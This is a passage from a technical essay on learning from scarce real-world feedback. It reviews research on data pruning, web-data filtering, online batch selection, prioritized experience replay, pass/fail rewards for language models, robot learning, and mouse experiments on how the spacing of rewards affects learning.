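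Pruning went much further with a pretrained model. A network that had already learned from a large set of other photographs needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match the accuracy it reached with the whole set. This fits the theory, since a pretrained model starts with much of the outline. However, the pruning score measured how wrong a group of briefly trained networks were about each photograph, so computing it required the correct labels for all 50,000. The experiment used 90% fewer examples for fine-tuning (adapting a pretrained model to a new task), but it still required collecting and labeling the whole set.

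### What happens when little is kept

The promised exponential gain depends on keeping only a small fraction of the data, where pruning by score tends to fail. In *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, Ayed and Hayou (2023) explain why most scoring methods did worse than random choice in earlier experiments when developers kept 30% of the data or less.

When outcomes are noisy, keeping only the most surprising examples can teach a model the reverse of the true pattern. Suppose most seedlings survive in mild soil and most die in salty soil, but a few weak ones die in the mild soil and a few hardy ones survive in the salty soil. A score that favours surprising outcomes will select those exceptions. If the developer keeps only a small fraction of the examples, nearly all the seedlings left from mild soil will be dead and nearly all those from salty soil will be alive, so the model will learn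 that salt is good for plants. Ayed and Hayou produced this kind of reversal in a simulation that kept 20% of the examples.

More data does not fix the problem, because selecting by the score still removes the same kinds of example. Ayed and Hayou proved that, for yes-or-no questions with noisy answers and a flexible enough model, any score that depends on the answers does worse than random choice when the fraction of data kept falls below some threshold, however large the original collection. Sorscher's perceptron avoids this because its teacher labels every example correctly. As with active learning, the exponential improvement depends on clean answers.

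A score computed without the answers avoids the reversal because it leaves the mix of live and dead seedlings in each kind of soil unchanged. But the model still gets no examples from the soils the score excludes. As a simple fix, Ayed and Hayou propose filling part of the selection with random examples from those the score rejected and giving them extra weight. From a million examples, a developer might keep the 180,000 hardest and a random 20,000 of the remaining 820,000, counting each random one 41 times. This removes the distortion but does not always work better than choosing every example at random.

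Language models also seem to need variety. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared five difficulty scores with random selection, which was consistently competitive and often the best. They also grouped similar questions into clusters and measured how closely each subset matched the full set's distribution over the clusters. Random samples matched best, and subsets that matched less closely tended to produce lower accuracy, with correlations between mismatch and accuracy of −0.71 to −0.90.

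Pandia and colleagues next built a method that aims only for coverage, by taking one example from each cluster. On the three question sets, it did about as well as random choice. On a more varied collection of 50,000 training examples, fine-tuning on 5% of the data matched or slightly exceeded full fine-tuning on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. But random choice at 5% came within about one percentage point of full fine-tuning on the first test and matched the coverage method on the second, so these tests are not very demanding. On a programming test, the model fine-tuned on 5% scored 32%, against 46% with all the data, so some skills apparently need many more examples than others.

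Four of the five difficulty scores require training a model on the full dataset first, and one of those requires doing it twice. A developer who trains only one model would therefore spend more computation on choosing the data than training on the smaller dataset could save.

### Unfiltered web pages

Developers of language models routinely discard most of the web text they collect. One widely used recipe keeps only about 1% to 2% of it. Their filters target poor quality more than redundancy, but here too the question is whether the model loses anything without the discarded data.

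Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested data filtering on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The samples ranged from 670 million to 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared five filters with no filter and trained each model on its data many times over.

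| Filter | Share of text kept |
|---|---|
| Common English function words present | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality test) | 2.1% |

The filters helped when models were small or training runs were short, but models of at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filters. The tests measured how well the models predicted text from three cleaner collections, so training on messy pages had improved performance even on clean text.

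Mohri and colleagues then took further web pages, shuffled the words of each into random order and added them to the training data. This made a model with 15 million parameters worse. A model with 330 million parameters ended up better than without the shuffled pages, even when they made up most of its data. The exception was when they amounted to eight times the original sample, where the model had not yet caught up when training stopped. A shuffled page about Paris still contains "France" and "capital", and a large enough model can use that. The models learned nothing from pages of invented words, but these did larger models little harm. False statements that look like true ones would probably be worse, but in a brief search on four school and university subjects, the researchers found at least ten times as many pages supporting the correct answers as contradicting them.

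Mohri and colleagues project that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to beat training on its filtered version, with RefinedWeb as the filter. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ for 2030. The projection extrapolates far beyond their data, since the archive is 24,000 times larger than their largest sample. They expect filtering to remain important as long as computation is scarce.

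Their experiment resembles the feedback bottleneck in one respect, because it fixes the amount of data and lets computation grow. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, roughly the text of a hundred novels, so the model had to train on them repeatedly. Under those conditions, discarding data wasted experience to save computation that was not scarce.

Developers can instead use more computation to get more from the same data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each text twice per step, once as written and once with random words hidden. They estimate that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. If the laboratory could achieve the same gain with its tumour cells, it would save experience, needing about 460 dishes instead of 600 and finishing 1.4 weeks earlier. This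 is only an illustration, because the estimate comes from language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Choosing during training

A fixed subset can become outdated as the model learns. With *online batch selection*, the software chooses again at each training step. It draws a large batch of candidates, scores them, and trains the model on the best few.

The best-known score is RHO-LOSS, which Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*. It subtracts one error from another:

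**score = error of the current model − error of a small model trained on separate data**

In a collection of clothing photographs from the web, a photograph of a coat that the current model already recognises gets a low score because the model's error is small. If somebody has mislabelled the coat as a dress, both models disagree with the label and their errors largely cancel, so the score is low again. The highest scores go to photographs that the current model gets wrong and the small model gets right, which the current model can presumably still learn. Subtracting the small model's error matters because simpler methods, which pick whatever the current model gets most wrong, select many mislabelled examples. In a test where Mindermann and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels, those methods chose corrupted examples far more often than random choice did.

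RHO-LOSS also skips unusual examples, since the small model has seen few of them and gets them wrong too. In a test where a fifth of the classes supplied 80% of the data, it chose somewhat fewer examples from the uncommon classes than random selection did. This makes sense when the goal is average accuracy, but for a self-driving car it could remove the rare events that matter most.

On a million clothing photographs, RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection, averaged over several kinds of network, and reached 72% accuracy instead of 70%. Computation fell only 2.7-fold in the reported comparison, because the software scored ten candidates for each one it trained on. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists two further uses of computation, training the small model and running it once over the whole dataset. Developers can spread both over many training runs. Every candidate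 needed a label before the software could score it. Mindermann and colleagues state that their setting assumes abundant data and scarce training time, which is the reverse of a feedback bottleneck.

Whether selection saves any computation depends on the cost of scoring. Evans, Pathak and colleagues, in *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, express the condition as an inequality:

**(3 × F_learn + ρ × F_score) × β + 3 × F_ref < 3 × F_learn**

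F_learn is the computation needed to run the main model once on an example, and a training update takes about three times that. F_score is the computation needed to score one candidate, ρ is the number of candidates per example trained on, and F_ref is the computation needed to run the reference model, a separate model whose error the score subtracts. β is the number of updates needed, as a fraction of the number needed with random choice. In one experiment with ρ = 2, scoring with models that used a quarter of the main model's computation cut updates by 31%, but by this formula total computation would rise by about 17%. With scoring models that used 1/47 of the main model's computation, updates fell by only 26%, but total computation would fall by about 22%. In the same study, RHO-LOSS with a small reference model did not reduce updates on a much larger photograph collection, and it used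 79% more computation than random choice.

The study's own methods, ClassAct for classifying photographs and ActiveCLIP for matching pictures with captions, needed 46% and 51% fewer updates, respectively. A later method, JEST, selects whole batches of captioned pictures together. The model learns to tell each picture's caption from the others in its batch, so it learns more from a picture of a spaniel when the batch contains other spaniels than when it contains lorries. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) report in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* that JEST needed up to 13 times fewer training steps and, with a less compute-intensive form of scoring, about 10 times less computation. JEST relied on a reference model trained on at least 100 million carefully filtered captioned pictures.

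These savings are large, but every method had to examine the candidates it rejected. A method that discards half of its candidates examines twice as many examples as it trains on. The table makes this calculation for the published results. All figures are relative to random selection at equal performance, and repeated examples are counted each time.

| Method | Share of candidates discarded | Examples trained on | Examples examined |
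|---|---|---|---|
| ClassAct | 50% | 54% | 108% |
| ActiveCLIP | 50% | 49% | 98% |
| JEST | 50% | 67% | 133% |
| JEST | 80% | 33% | 167% |
| JEST | 90% | 22% | 223% |

The most selective version of JEST trained on less than a quarter as many examples but examined more than twice as many. That is an excellent tradeoff when the examples are pictures already on the internet. But a robot learning to grasp a cup would have to make another attempt to produce each candidate example, so the same method would more than double the time it spends collecting experience.

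### How pruning could still save experience

Pruning could save more than computation where cases are cheap to collect but their outcomes are expensive to measure. Sorscher and colleagues developed a pruning score that needs no labels. A network trained on unlabelled photographs sorts them into clusters of similar pictures, and each picture is scored by its distance from the centre of its cluster. Developers discard the most typical pictures, those nearest the centre, which tend to be near copies of one another. On ImageNet, this score matched the best label-based one as long as at least 70% to 80% of the photographs were kept. In principle, developers could apply it before paying anybody to label the remaining pictures.

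In the laboratory, a 20% cut would mean examining 480 dishes instead of 600. If examining them is the slow step, that saves 1.2 weeks out of 18. The saving is modest, but unlike active learning, this approach adds no rounds of waiting, because the laboratory selects all the dishes at the start. The ImageNet result does not quite establish that this would work. All the scores made rare classes even rarer, and the researchers corrected for this by partly rebalancing the classes, a step that they describe as essential and that requires labels.

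Better measurements may save more experience than better selection. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, treat noisy data as a smaller amount of clean data. For yes-or-no answers that are wrong at random with probability η, the effective number of examples is the actual number times (1 − 2η)². At a 10% error rate, 600 tests are equivalent to 384 error-free ones, so eliminating the errors would reduce the number of tests needed by 36%.

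Pruning can also shorten the wait between rounds if part of that wait is spent on computation. If retraining the laboratory's model took one of the four weeks in each round, halving the training time would save a week and a half over three rounds. Retraining is unlikely to take that long in the tumour-cell example, but training a large model can take months.

Pruning is probably most promising as a guide to what data to collect next. If the first 600 dishes show that all the compounds in one chemical family act alike, the laboratory can leave most of that family out of the next 600. There is some evidence that what a model learns about useful data in one collection applies to another. ActiveCLIP worked better on a large, noisy collection of captioned pictures when its reference model was trained on a different, cleaner collection than when it was trained on the noisy one. But the laboratory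 only saves an interaction if it can recognise a redundant trial before running it. It can do this when it knows a compound's structure, whereas a driver can't tell in advance which miles will be uneventful.

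## What is gained by replaying the most informative experiences?

Replaying stored experience can greatly reduce the number of real-world trials a learner needs, but most of that reduction comes from using each experience many times. Choosing the most informative experiences to replay adds less benefit, and in several careful comparisons it added none.

### How prioritized replay works

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A robot learning to pick up a cup observes the scene, moves its gripper, receives a reward if it now holds the cup, and observes the scene again. Each such step is called a *transition*. The simplest programs learn from each transition once and then discard it. With *experience replay*, which Long-Ji Lin proposed in the early 1990s, the program stores its transitions and keeps training on random samples of them. DQN, a DeepMind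 program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image, kept its latest million transitions and trained on each about eight times.

Under random replay, the lucky grasp that first lifted the cup is no more likely to come up than any of the thousands of failures stored with it. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, introduced prioritized replay, which favours transitions with a large prediction error δ (delta):

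**δ = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)**

Q(s, a) is the program's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in situation s. The first two terms give a better-informed estimate one step later, by adding the reward r just received to the estimated value of the best action a′ in the new situation s′. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the estimate for closing the gripper was 0.2 and the robot then got the cup, ending the attempt with a reward of 1, the error is 0.8.

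The software gives each transition i a priority p_i and draws it with probability P(i):

**p_i = |δ_i| + ε**

**P(i) = p_i^α / Σ p_k^α**

The small constant ε gives even perfectly predicted transitions some chance of being replayed, and the sum runs over all N transitions in the memory. The exponent α sets how strongly sampling favors high-priority transitions. When α is 0, every transition is equally likely to be replayed, and when α is 1, the probability is proportional to the priority.

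Suppose a memory of 10,000 transitions contains one with an error of 1, while the rest have errors of 0.01. With α = 0.6, a setting that Schaul and colleagues used, and ignoring ε, the surprising transition has a weight of 1. Each ordinary transition has a weight of 0.01^0.6, or about 0.063, and together they total about 631. The software draws the surprising transition about once in 632 draws, compared with once in 10,000 under uniform sampling, or about 16 times as often. With α = 1, the surprising transition would be drawn about 99 times as often as under uniform sampling.

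Drawing some transitions more often distorts the averages that the program is trying to learn. A robot that kept replaying one lucky grasp would overestimate how often such grasps work. To correct for this, the software multiplies each update by a weight:

**w_i = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β**

With β = 1 the correction is complete, and each update from the surprising transition shrinks to about a sixteenth of its normal size. The program then takes about 16 small steps instead of one large one. This is safer for a neural network, because a large step can damage what it has learned about other situations. Schaul and colleagues gradually raised β to 1 during training because they expected the distortion to matter most near the end.

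### A cliff and 57 video games

Schaul and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a learner walking along a cliff. At each of n positions, it chooses between a right and a wrong action. A wrong action ends the attempt, and the only reward comes after n right actions in a row. With 16 positions, a learner that chooses at random succeeds about once in 65,000 attempts. The researchers stored one success among many failures and counted the updates the learner needed to learn the value of each action. With large memories, prioritized replay needed far fewer updates than uniform replay, and the number of updates differed between methods by several orders of magnitude.

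But every method started with the same memory, which already contained the success. Prioritizing saved computation but did not reduce the 65,000 attempts, because a learner can replay a rare informative event only after it has happened.

The Atari experiments did measure a saving in experience, because the program trained once for every four interactions with or without priorities. Prioritized replay raised DQN's median score over 49 games from 48% to 106% of a human tester's. When Schaul and colleagues added it to Double DQN, a stronger program, the median over 57 games rose from 111% to as much as 128%. With priorities, Double DQN also reached its earlier peak performance after 38% or 47% of the training, depending on which priority formula it used, so it needed about half as many interactions.

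*Rainbow* (2017) combined prioritized replay with five other improvements to DQN and then removed them one at a time. Prioritized replay was one of the two most important components. The full program beat the version without prioritized replay in 53 of 57 games.

### Why the advantage often disappears

Later comparisons were less favourable. Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, tested several versions of prioritized replay on four small control problems, such as driving an underpowered car up a hill, with 100 runs for each method. None learned consistently faster than uniform replay. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, gave Atari-playing programs ten times as much replay memory, which should have made good selection more useful. Adding prioritized replay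 to DQN did not help it benefit from the larger memory.

One reason is that random outcomes look informative, much as mislabelled photographs do when software selects training data by error. If a cup sometimes slips for no discernible reason, the robot will keep replaying those attempts. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, showed this with five slot machines that had the same average payout but different amounts of variation. Error-based priorities concentrated on the most erratic machine, and the program estimated the payouts less accurately as a result. Their alternative compares the uncertainty E that further learning could remove with the noise A that would remain:

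**priority = ½ × log(1 + E / A)**

The program estimates E partly from the disagreement among ten slightly different predictors. On 57 Atari games, this priority gave a higher median score than the error-based one, even when both programs used ten predictors. However, noise is probably not the whole explanation, because Panahi and colleagues also built a version that averages out the noise, and it only tied with uniform replay on most of their control problems.

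Most stored priorities are also outdated, because the software recalculates a transition's error only when it replays that transition. Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*, refreshed every priority after each update and found a clear improvement on the car problem. Panahi and colleagues refreshed theirs every ten steps and found no advantage over uniform replay on the same problem. The results may differ because Pan and colleagues deliberately used a very small network, in which each update disturbs many other predictions.

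Neural networks can also overfit the transitions they are trained on most often. Panahi and colleagues trained a network with the simplest form of prioritized replay on a chain of 50 positions with a reward only at the end. The network probably trained so often on the rewarding step that it overestimated the value of nearby positions. That created new errors, which led to more replay. A program that stored a separate value for each position in a table did not have this problem, because changing one value did not change the others.

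Pan and colleagues proved that, for a standard squared error, prioritizing by error has the same effect on average as sampling uniformly and penalizing the cube of the error. This speeds up learning early on, when errors are large. But in an experiment with only 400 training examples, most of the advantage disappeared, because so few examples gave a poor picture of where the large errors were. This is the most important finding for the feedback bottleneck, because a learner short of real-world experience has the same problem, as it did with data pruning.

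### Using each experience more often

The *replay ratio* is the number of training updates per interaction. DQN's was 0.25, or one update for every four interactions. Raising the ratio lets a program learn more from the same experience but requires more computation.

*When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) does fairly well at separating the gain from more replay from the gain from prioritizing. The experiment raised the replay ratio of Rainbow, which already used prioritized replay, from 0.25 to 1. After 70,000 interactions, the modified version matched a competitor that had used about 100,000. Rainbow with its original settings did much worse with so little experience. Both versions prioritized, so prioritizing cannot explain the difference. The higher replay ratio may not explain all of it either, because the modified version also started replay earlier and counted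 rewards over more steps.

The usual test for such programs is *Atari 100k*, which allows 100,000 interactions in each of 26 games. That is 111 minutes of play per game, about as long as the human tester practised. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a program with a replay ratio of 8, which is 32 times DQN's. After two hours of play, BBF roughly matched the level DQN reached after 256 hours.

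A high replay ratio alone would not have achieved this. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how networks overfit their earliest experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. The remedy is to reset part of the network periodically and let it relearn from the stored transitions. BBF does this every 40,000 updates. It also uses a larger network and a penalty on large weights, and its performance dropped when Schwarzer and colleagues removed these features.

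A program can take reuse further by learning a *world model*, which predicts what each action will lead to, and then practising inside those predictions. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that in this approach real interaction serves only to build the model. EfficientZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), uses a learned model to look ahead before each move. It was the first program to exceed the human tester's mean and median scores after two hours of play, though it beat the human in only 14 of the 26 games.

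The table compares three programs on Atari 100k, with scores scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, so a few very easy games cannot inflate it.

| Program | Mean | Interquartile mean | Computing time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 1.90 | not given | 8.5 hours on four graphics processors |
| BBF | not given | above 1.0 in 2023, 0.84 in a 2026 rerun | 10 hours on half a graphics processor |
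| DreamerV3 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 4 to 4.5 hours on one graphics processor |

The rerun comes from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), where a version of BBF with several networks reached 0.96. These programs are still uneven across games. In the game-by-game scores listed in *NASDAQ* (2026), DreamerV3 beat the human tester on average but scored 0 in Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road before it earns anything. The program probably never got across during its two hours, so it had no success to replay.

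Saving experience can also take a lot of computing time. DIAMOND, another program with a world model, needed 145 to 150 hours of computing for the same 111 minutes of play, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). A robot with such a program could collect its experience in an afternoon and then wait six days for training to finish. If a simpler program could learn the same skill from three times as much experience, the robot would learn less per interaction but much more per day.

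Some recent programs learn without any interaction of their own. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft entirely from recordings of people playing. An earlier version had to play for up to 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 still relied on experience of the game, but people supplied it.

General knowledge can replace experience too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a player must discover by acting. In *Tycho* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 30% fewer actions than the official human baseline on the levels it completed. Letting an agent write and correct a small program simulating each game improved its overall efficiency further.

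### Robots that learn on real hardware

Atari researchers limit play to two hours by choice, since a computer could run the games day and night. Robot researchers can't collect experience that freely, and *WorldSample* (2026) still describes the cost of physical trial and error as the fundamental bottleneck for robots that learn to handle objects.

The time needed has nevertheless fallen a great deal. *Mulligan* (2026) compares QT-Opt, a grasping system from 2018 that took months of robot time across a fleet, with two later methods, SERL and CQN, that train a single robot in minutes. Part of this drop is due to easier tasks, since SERL and CQN start each attempt from a narrow range of positions, whereas QT-Opt's robots learned to pick up objects they had never seen.

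Part of the gain also comes from human help. In 2024, Jianlan Luo and colleagues reported that a method called HIL-SERL achieved near-perfect success on tasks such as inserting computer components, after 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task. A person first demonstrated each task and then corrected the robot during training. Demonstrations can take as long as the robot's own practice. In *Res-HIL* (2026), recording 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole and an hour for handling a cable.

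World models also help on physical robots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), a robot learned to dribble a ball into a goal on a small pitch. During training, a learner that used part of a world model as its memory scored nine goals, one with a simpler memory scored four, and one with no memory scored none. In later tests, they scored within four minutes in 100%, 80% and 0% of attempts. The goal counts are small, so the gap between 100% and 80% may be due to chance.

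*PICA* (2026) started from a pretrained model that controlled a robot arm and succeeded in 21 of 30 trials at tasks such as stacking blocks. A version that kept learning while it worked succeeded in 26 of 30. The five extra successes could be luck, and some of the improvement may have come from Astra, a much larger model that controlled about a fifth of the arm's actions in the learning version.

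### How much can a pass or fail teach?

When developers train a language model on rollouts, its complete attempts at a task, software often marks each one as a pass or a fail. The average information in that result, measured in bits, depends on the pass rate p:

**H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)**

Each result carries 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, but only 0.08 bits on average at 1%, because the developer could have predicted nearly every failure. At the 1% rate, a pass is a rare informative event that carries 6.6 bits, but the model fails about 99 times for each pass.

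In a common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the software compares the rollouts with one another. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives the formula:

**advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)**

Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and rollouts with negative advantages less likely. If one of 16 rollouts passes, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a pass rate of 1%, the chance that a group contains both a pass and a failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁶ − 0.01¹⁶, or about 15%.

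| Pass rate | Bits per result | Groups of 16 with both outcomes | Rollouts per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | nearly 100% | 16 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 81% | 20 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 15% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.6% | about 1,000 |

*Difficulty filtering* removes problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. DAPO, a training method that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, drops a problem from the batch if its rollouts all pass or all fail, and samples others until the batch is full. This makes each update more useful, but the model still has to generate the rollouts that DAPO discards. To avoid generating them, developers have to predict each problem's difficulty beforehand, for example from the model's earlier attempts. They also have to return to hard problems later, because a problem that the model solves 1% of the time may become useful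 once the model has learned from easier ones.

Storing rollouts is less common here than in video games. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most methods of this kind use only fresh rollouts. *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds that they typically treat all rollouts alike, although some are much more useful than others. One reason to prefer fresh rollouts is that the usual training formula assumes the current model produced them, and stored rollouts come from older versions of the model.

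*RLEP* (2025) collects correct solutions from one training run and mixes a few of them into each batch of fresh rollouts in a second run. The second run reached the first run's best score within a few updates and then exceeded it. A fair comparison would count the rollouts from both runs. *ExGRPO* (2025) also examines which stored rollouts are worth replaying, a question that earlier methods had largely neglected.

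A 2025 experiment seems to show that a model can learn a great deal from a single example. Yiping Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on one problem. Its score on 500 test problems rose from 36% to about 74%, as high as after training on some 1,200 problems. Training used only one correct answer, but the model attempted the problem a huge number of times.

The main objection is that the training brought out skill the model already had. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in the same year that random rewards raised the score of a larger model from the same family by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Since a random reward contains no information about mathematics, most of the skill must have come from earlier training. Such training is therefore useful to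 a developer whose model's earlier training covered the task, but much less useful for teaching a model the unwritten rules of a hospital's operating theatres, which it has had no chance to learn.

### When a rollout uses up real experience

The rollouts on mathematics problems needed only computation, because software could check every answer. A rollout requires real-world interaction when any part of the attempt or its evaluation happens outside the computer, such as talking with a customer or choosing a patient's treatment.

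Suppose the laboratory trained a language model to propose compounds, tested each proposal on a dish of tumour cells, and counted a compound as a pass if it killed most of them. With one dish per rollout and 16 rollouts per group, the laboratory's 600 dishes would make 37 groups. At a pass rate of 1%, only five or six of those groups would contain both a pass and a fail. The laboratory would do better to reward the model with the share of cells that died, which carries much more information than a pass or fail and which the technicians have to measure anyway.

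Relying on fresh rollouts would also greatly lengthen the wait. If every update needed new results from the current model, each would take its own four-week round, and a thousand updates would take about 77 years. With replay, the laboratory can keep to three rounds and update the model thousands of times on stored results between them. This is probably replay's most valuable contribution when feedback is slow. Prioritizing some results would add little, because four weeks is enough time for a computer to train on all 600 as often as is useful.

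## Do animals learn faster when rewards are rare?

Mice in a recent experiment learned about ten times as much from each reward when rewards came a tenth as often, but they learned no more per hour. This suggests that an animal can learn a lot from a rare event, but not that it can avoid waiting for the event to happen.

### Nine rewards or ninety-four

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of Pavlov's experiment, in which a dog learned that a bell meant food. The researchers held thirsty mice in front of a spout and played a quarter-second tone. One second later, a drop of sugar water appeared. One group of 19 mice then waited about 60 seconds for the next tone, and another 19 waited about 600. Each mouse trained for roughly an hour a day, long enough for 50 trials with the short gap and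 six with the long one.

Mice that have learned what the tone means start licking before the water arrives, and the researchers counted the trials before this early licking increased sharply. Mice with 600-second gaps needed 8.8 trials on average, and those with 60-second gaps needed 94, excluding two that never learned. Multiplying the trials by the gaps gives about 88 and 94 minutes, a difference well within chance, so nine out of ten of the more frequent rewards apparently didn't shorten the time needed to learn.

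Burke and colleagues repeated the comparison with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, and then tried a gap of one hour. The times in the table are slightly longer than the number of trials multiplied by the gap, because each trial took about four seconds.

| Gap between trials | Mice trained | Average trials to learn | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 | 176 | 100 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 19 | 94 | 101 minutes |
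| 300 seconds | 6 | 16.7 | 85 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 19 | 8.8 | 89 minutes |
| 1 hour | 5 | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

As the time between rewards grew from 30 to 600 seconds, the number of trials needed to learn fell almost exactly in proportion. Burke and colleagues infer that the amount an animal learns from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. The groups were so small that a modest difference in training time could have gone unnoticed. The rule clearly failed when rewards were an hour apart, where it predicted learning after 1.3 trials. Those mice needed the fewest rewards but more than twice as much training time.

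Teachers have long known that students remember more when they spread out their studying. In an interview for *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning* (Dolan, 2026), Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, the senior author of the mouse study, explained that this spacing effect implies that extra repetitions within the same period help less and less, whereas under the new rule they do not help at all.

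The researchers also measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning about rewards, in some of the mice. With 60-second gaps, the tone began to trigger a dopamine response after 36 trials, and early licking began 59 trials later. With 600-second gaps, the dopamine response began after 3.6 trials and early licking 5 trials later. The pattern also held for punishment. Mice shocked every 135 seconds learned to freeze at a warning tone after about a third as many shocks as mice shocked every 45 seconds, so both groups took about the same total time.

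### Spacing the rewards but not the tones

In the main experiments, longer gaps made both the rewards and the tones less frequent, so either could have caused the effect. To separate them, Burke and colleagues played the tone every 60 seconds to ten other mice but gave them water only half the time. These mice should have needed about 91 rewards to learn if the spacing of tones controlled learning, or about 44 if the spacing of rewards did. Eight of the ten learned, after 45 rewards on average. They had heard 87 tones by then, about as many as the mice that received water every time, so removing half the rewards had not slowed them down. However, they ended up licking less than half as much.

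The results were mixed in a harsher version, where water followed only 10% of the tones. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after a median of five rewards, close to the four needed with 600-second gaps. But early licking took a median of 16 rewards, compared with eight with 600-second gaps, and so about twice as much training time. Burke and colleagues consider dopamine the more sensitive measure of learning, because two mice in the 50% group developed the dopamine response without ever licking reliably. Still, learning has little practical benefit if the animal doesn't act on it.

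Other groups of mice helped rule out simpler explanations. Mice given only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly per trial as those given 50, so having few rewards per day did not explain the advantage of long gaps. Mice with ten minutes between rewards still learned in nine trials when a different, unrewarded tone sounded about once a minute. Another group received chocolate milk twice during each ten-minute gap and learned about the sugar water in 12 trials. Under the rule, they would have needed about 27 if they had treated the two drinks as the same reward, so mice seem to track each kind of reward mostly separately.

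### Looking back from the reward

In *temporal-difference learning*, the standard account of how dopamine drives learning, the brain predicts future rewards and corrects each prediction by some fraction of its error. DQN learns video games in much the same way. If each pairing of tone and water corrects 5% of the remaining error, the animal gets halfway to the right prediction after about 14 pairings, however far apart they are. A mouse given 50 pairings a day should then learn about eight times as fast as a mouse given six.

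Burke and colleagues favour *retrospective learning*, in which a reward makes the brain look back for whatever came before it. Their model first learns how often the tone precedes a reward. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often a reward follows the tone:

**P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)**

The model updates P(tone | reward) only when a reward arrives, but it updates the overall frequencies of rewards and tones continuously. Because the world can change, all of these estimates should cover the same stretch of the past. Suppose that stretch is about an hour. If rewards come every minute, the hour contains 60 of them, and each should contribute about a sixtieth of the estimate. If they come every ten minutes, there are only six, and each should contribute about a sixth. The general formula is:

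**α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(G / Δt) ≈ α₀ × G / Δt**

α is the fraction by which one reward shifts the estimate, G is the time between rewards, and α₀ is the fraction by which the overall frequencies shift in each short time step Δt. The approximation, which gives the proportional rule, holds while α is small. Since α cannot exceed 1, proportionality must fail at long enough gaps. That limit probably explains only part of the failure at one hour. With the settings that best fit the mice, the exact formula gives an α of 0.51 and the approximation gives 0.72. This difference is too small to turn 1.3 trials into 3.6.

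In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues give a practical reason for matching memory to the pace of events. An animal must remember long enough to find causes that came long before a reward, but not so long that it connects unrelated events.

The retrospective learning model had predicted the proportional rule before anyone tested it, and Namboodiri told Dolan that the team expected their first experiments to prove it wrong. The model also fitted the results better than its competitors, scoring 347 on a standard measure where lower is better, compared with 446 for the best version of temporal-difference learning. That version could learn about the gaps as well as the tones, but it still needed more training time when the gaps were longer. When the researchers added the new rule to it by hand, its score improved to 353. They object that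 temporal-difference learning offers no reason for such a rule, since it updates at every moment and not just at rewards, though this might not matter to an engineer.

### Rival explanations

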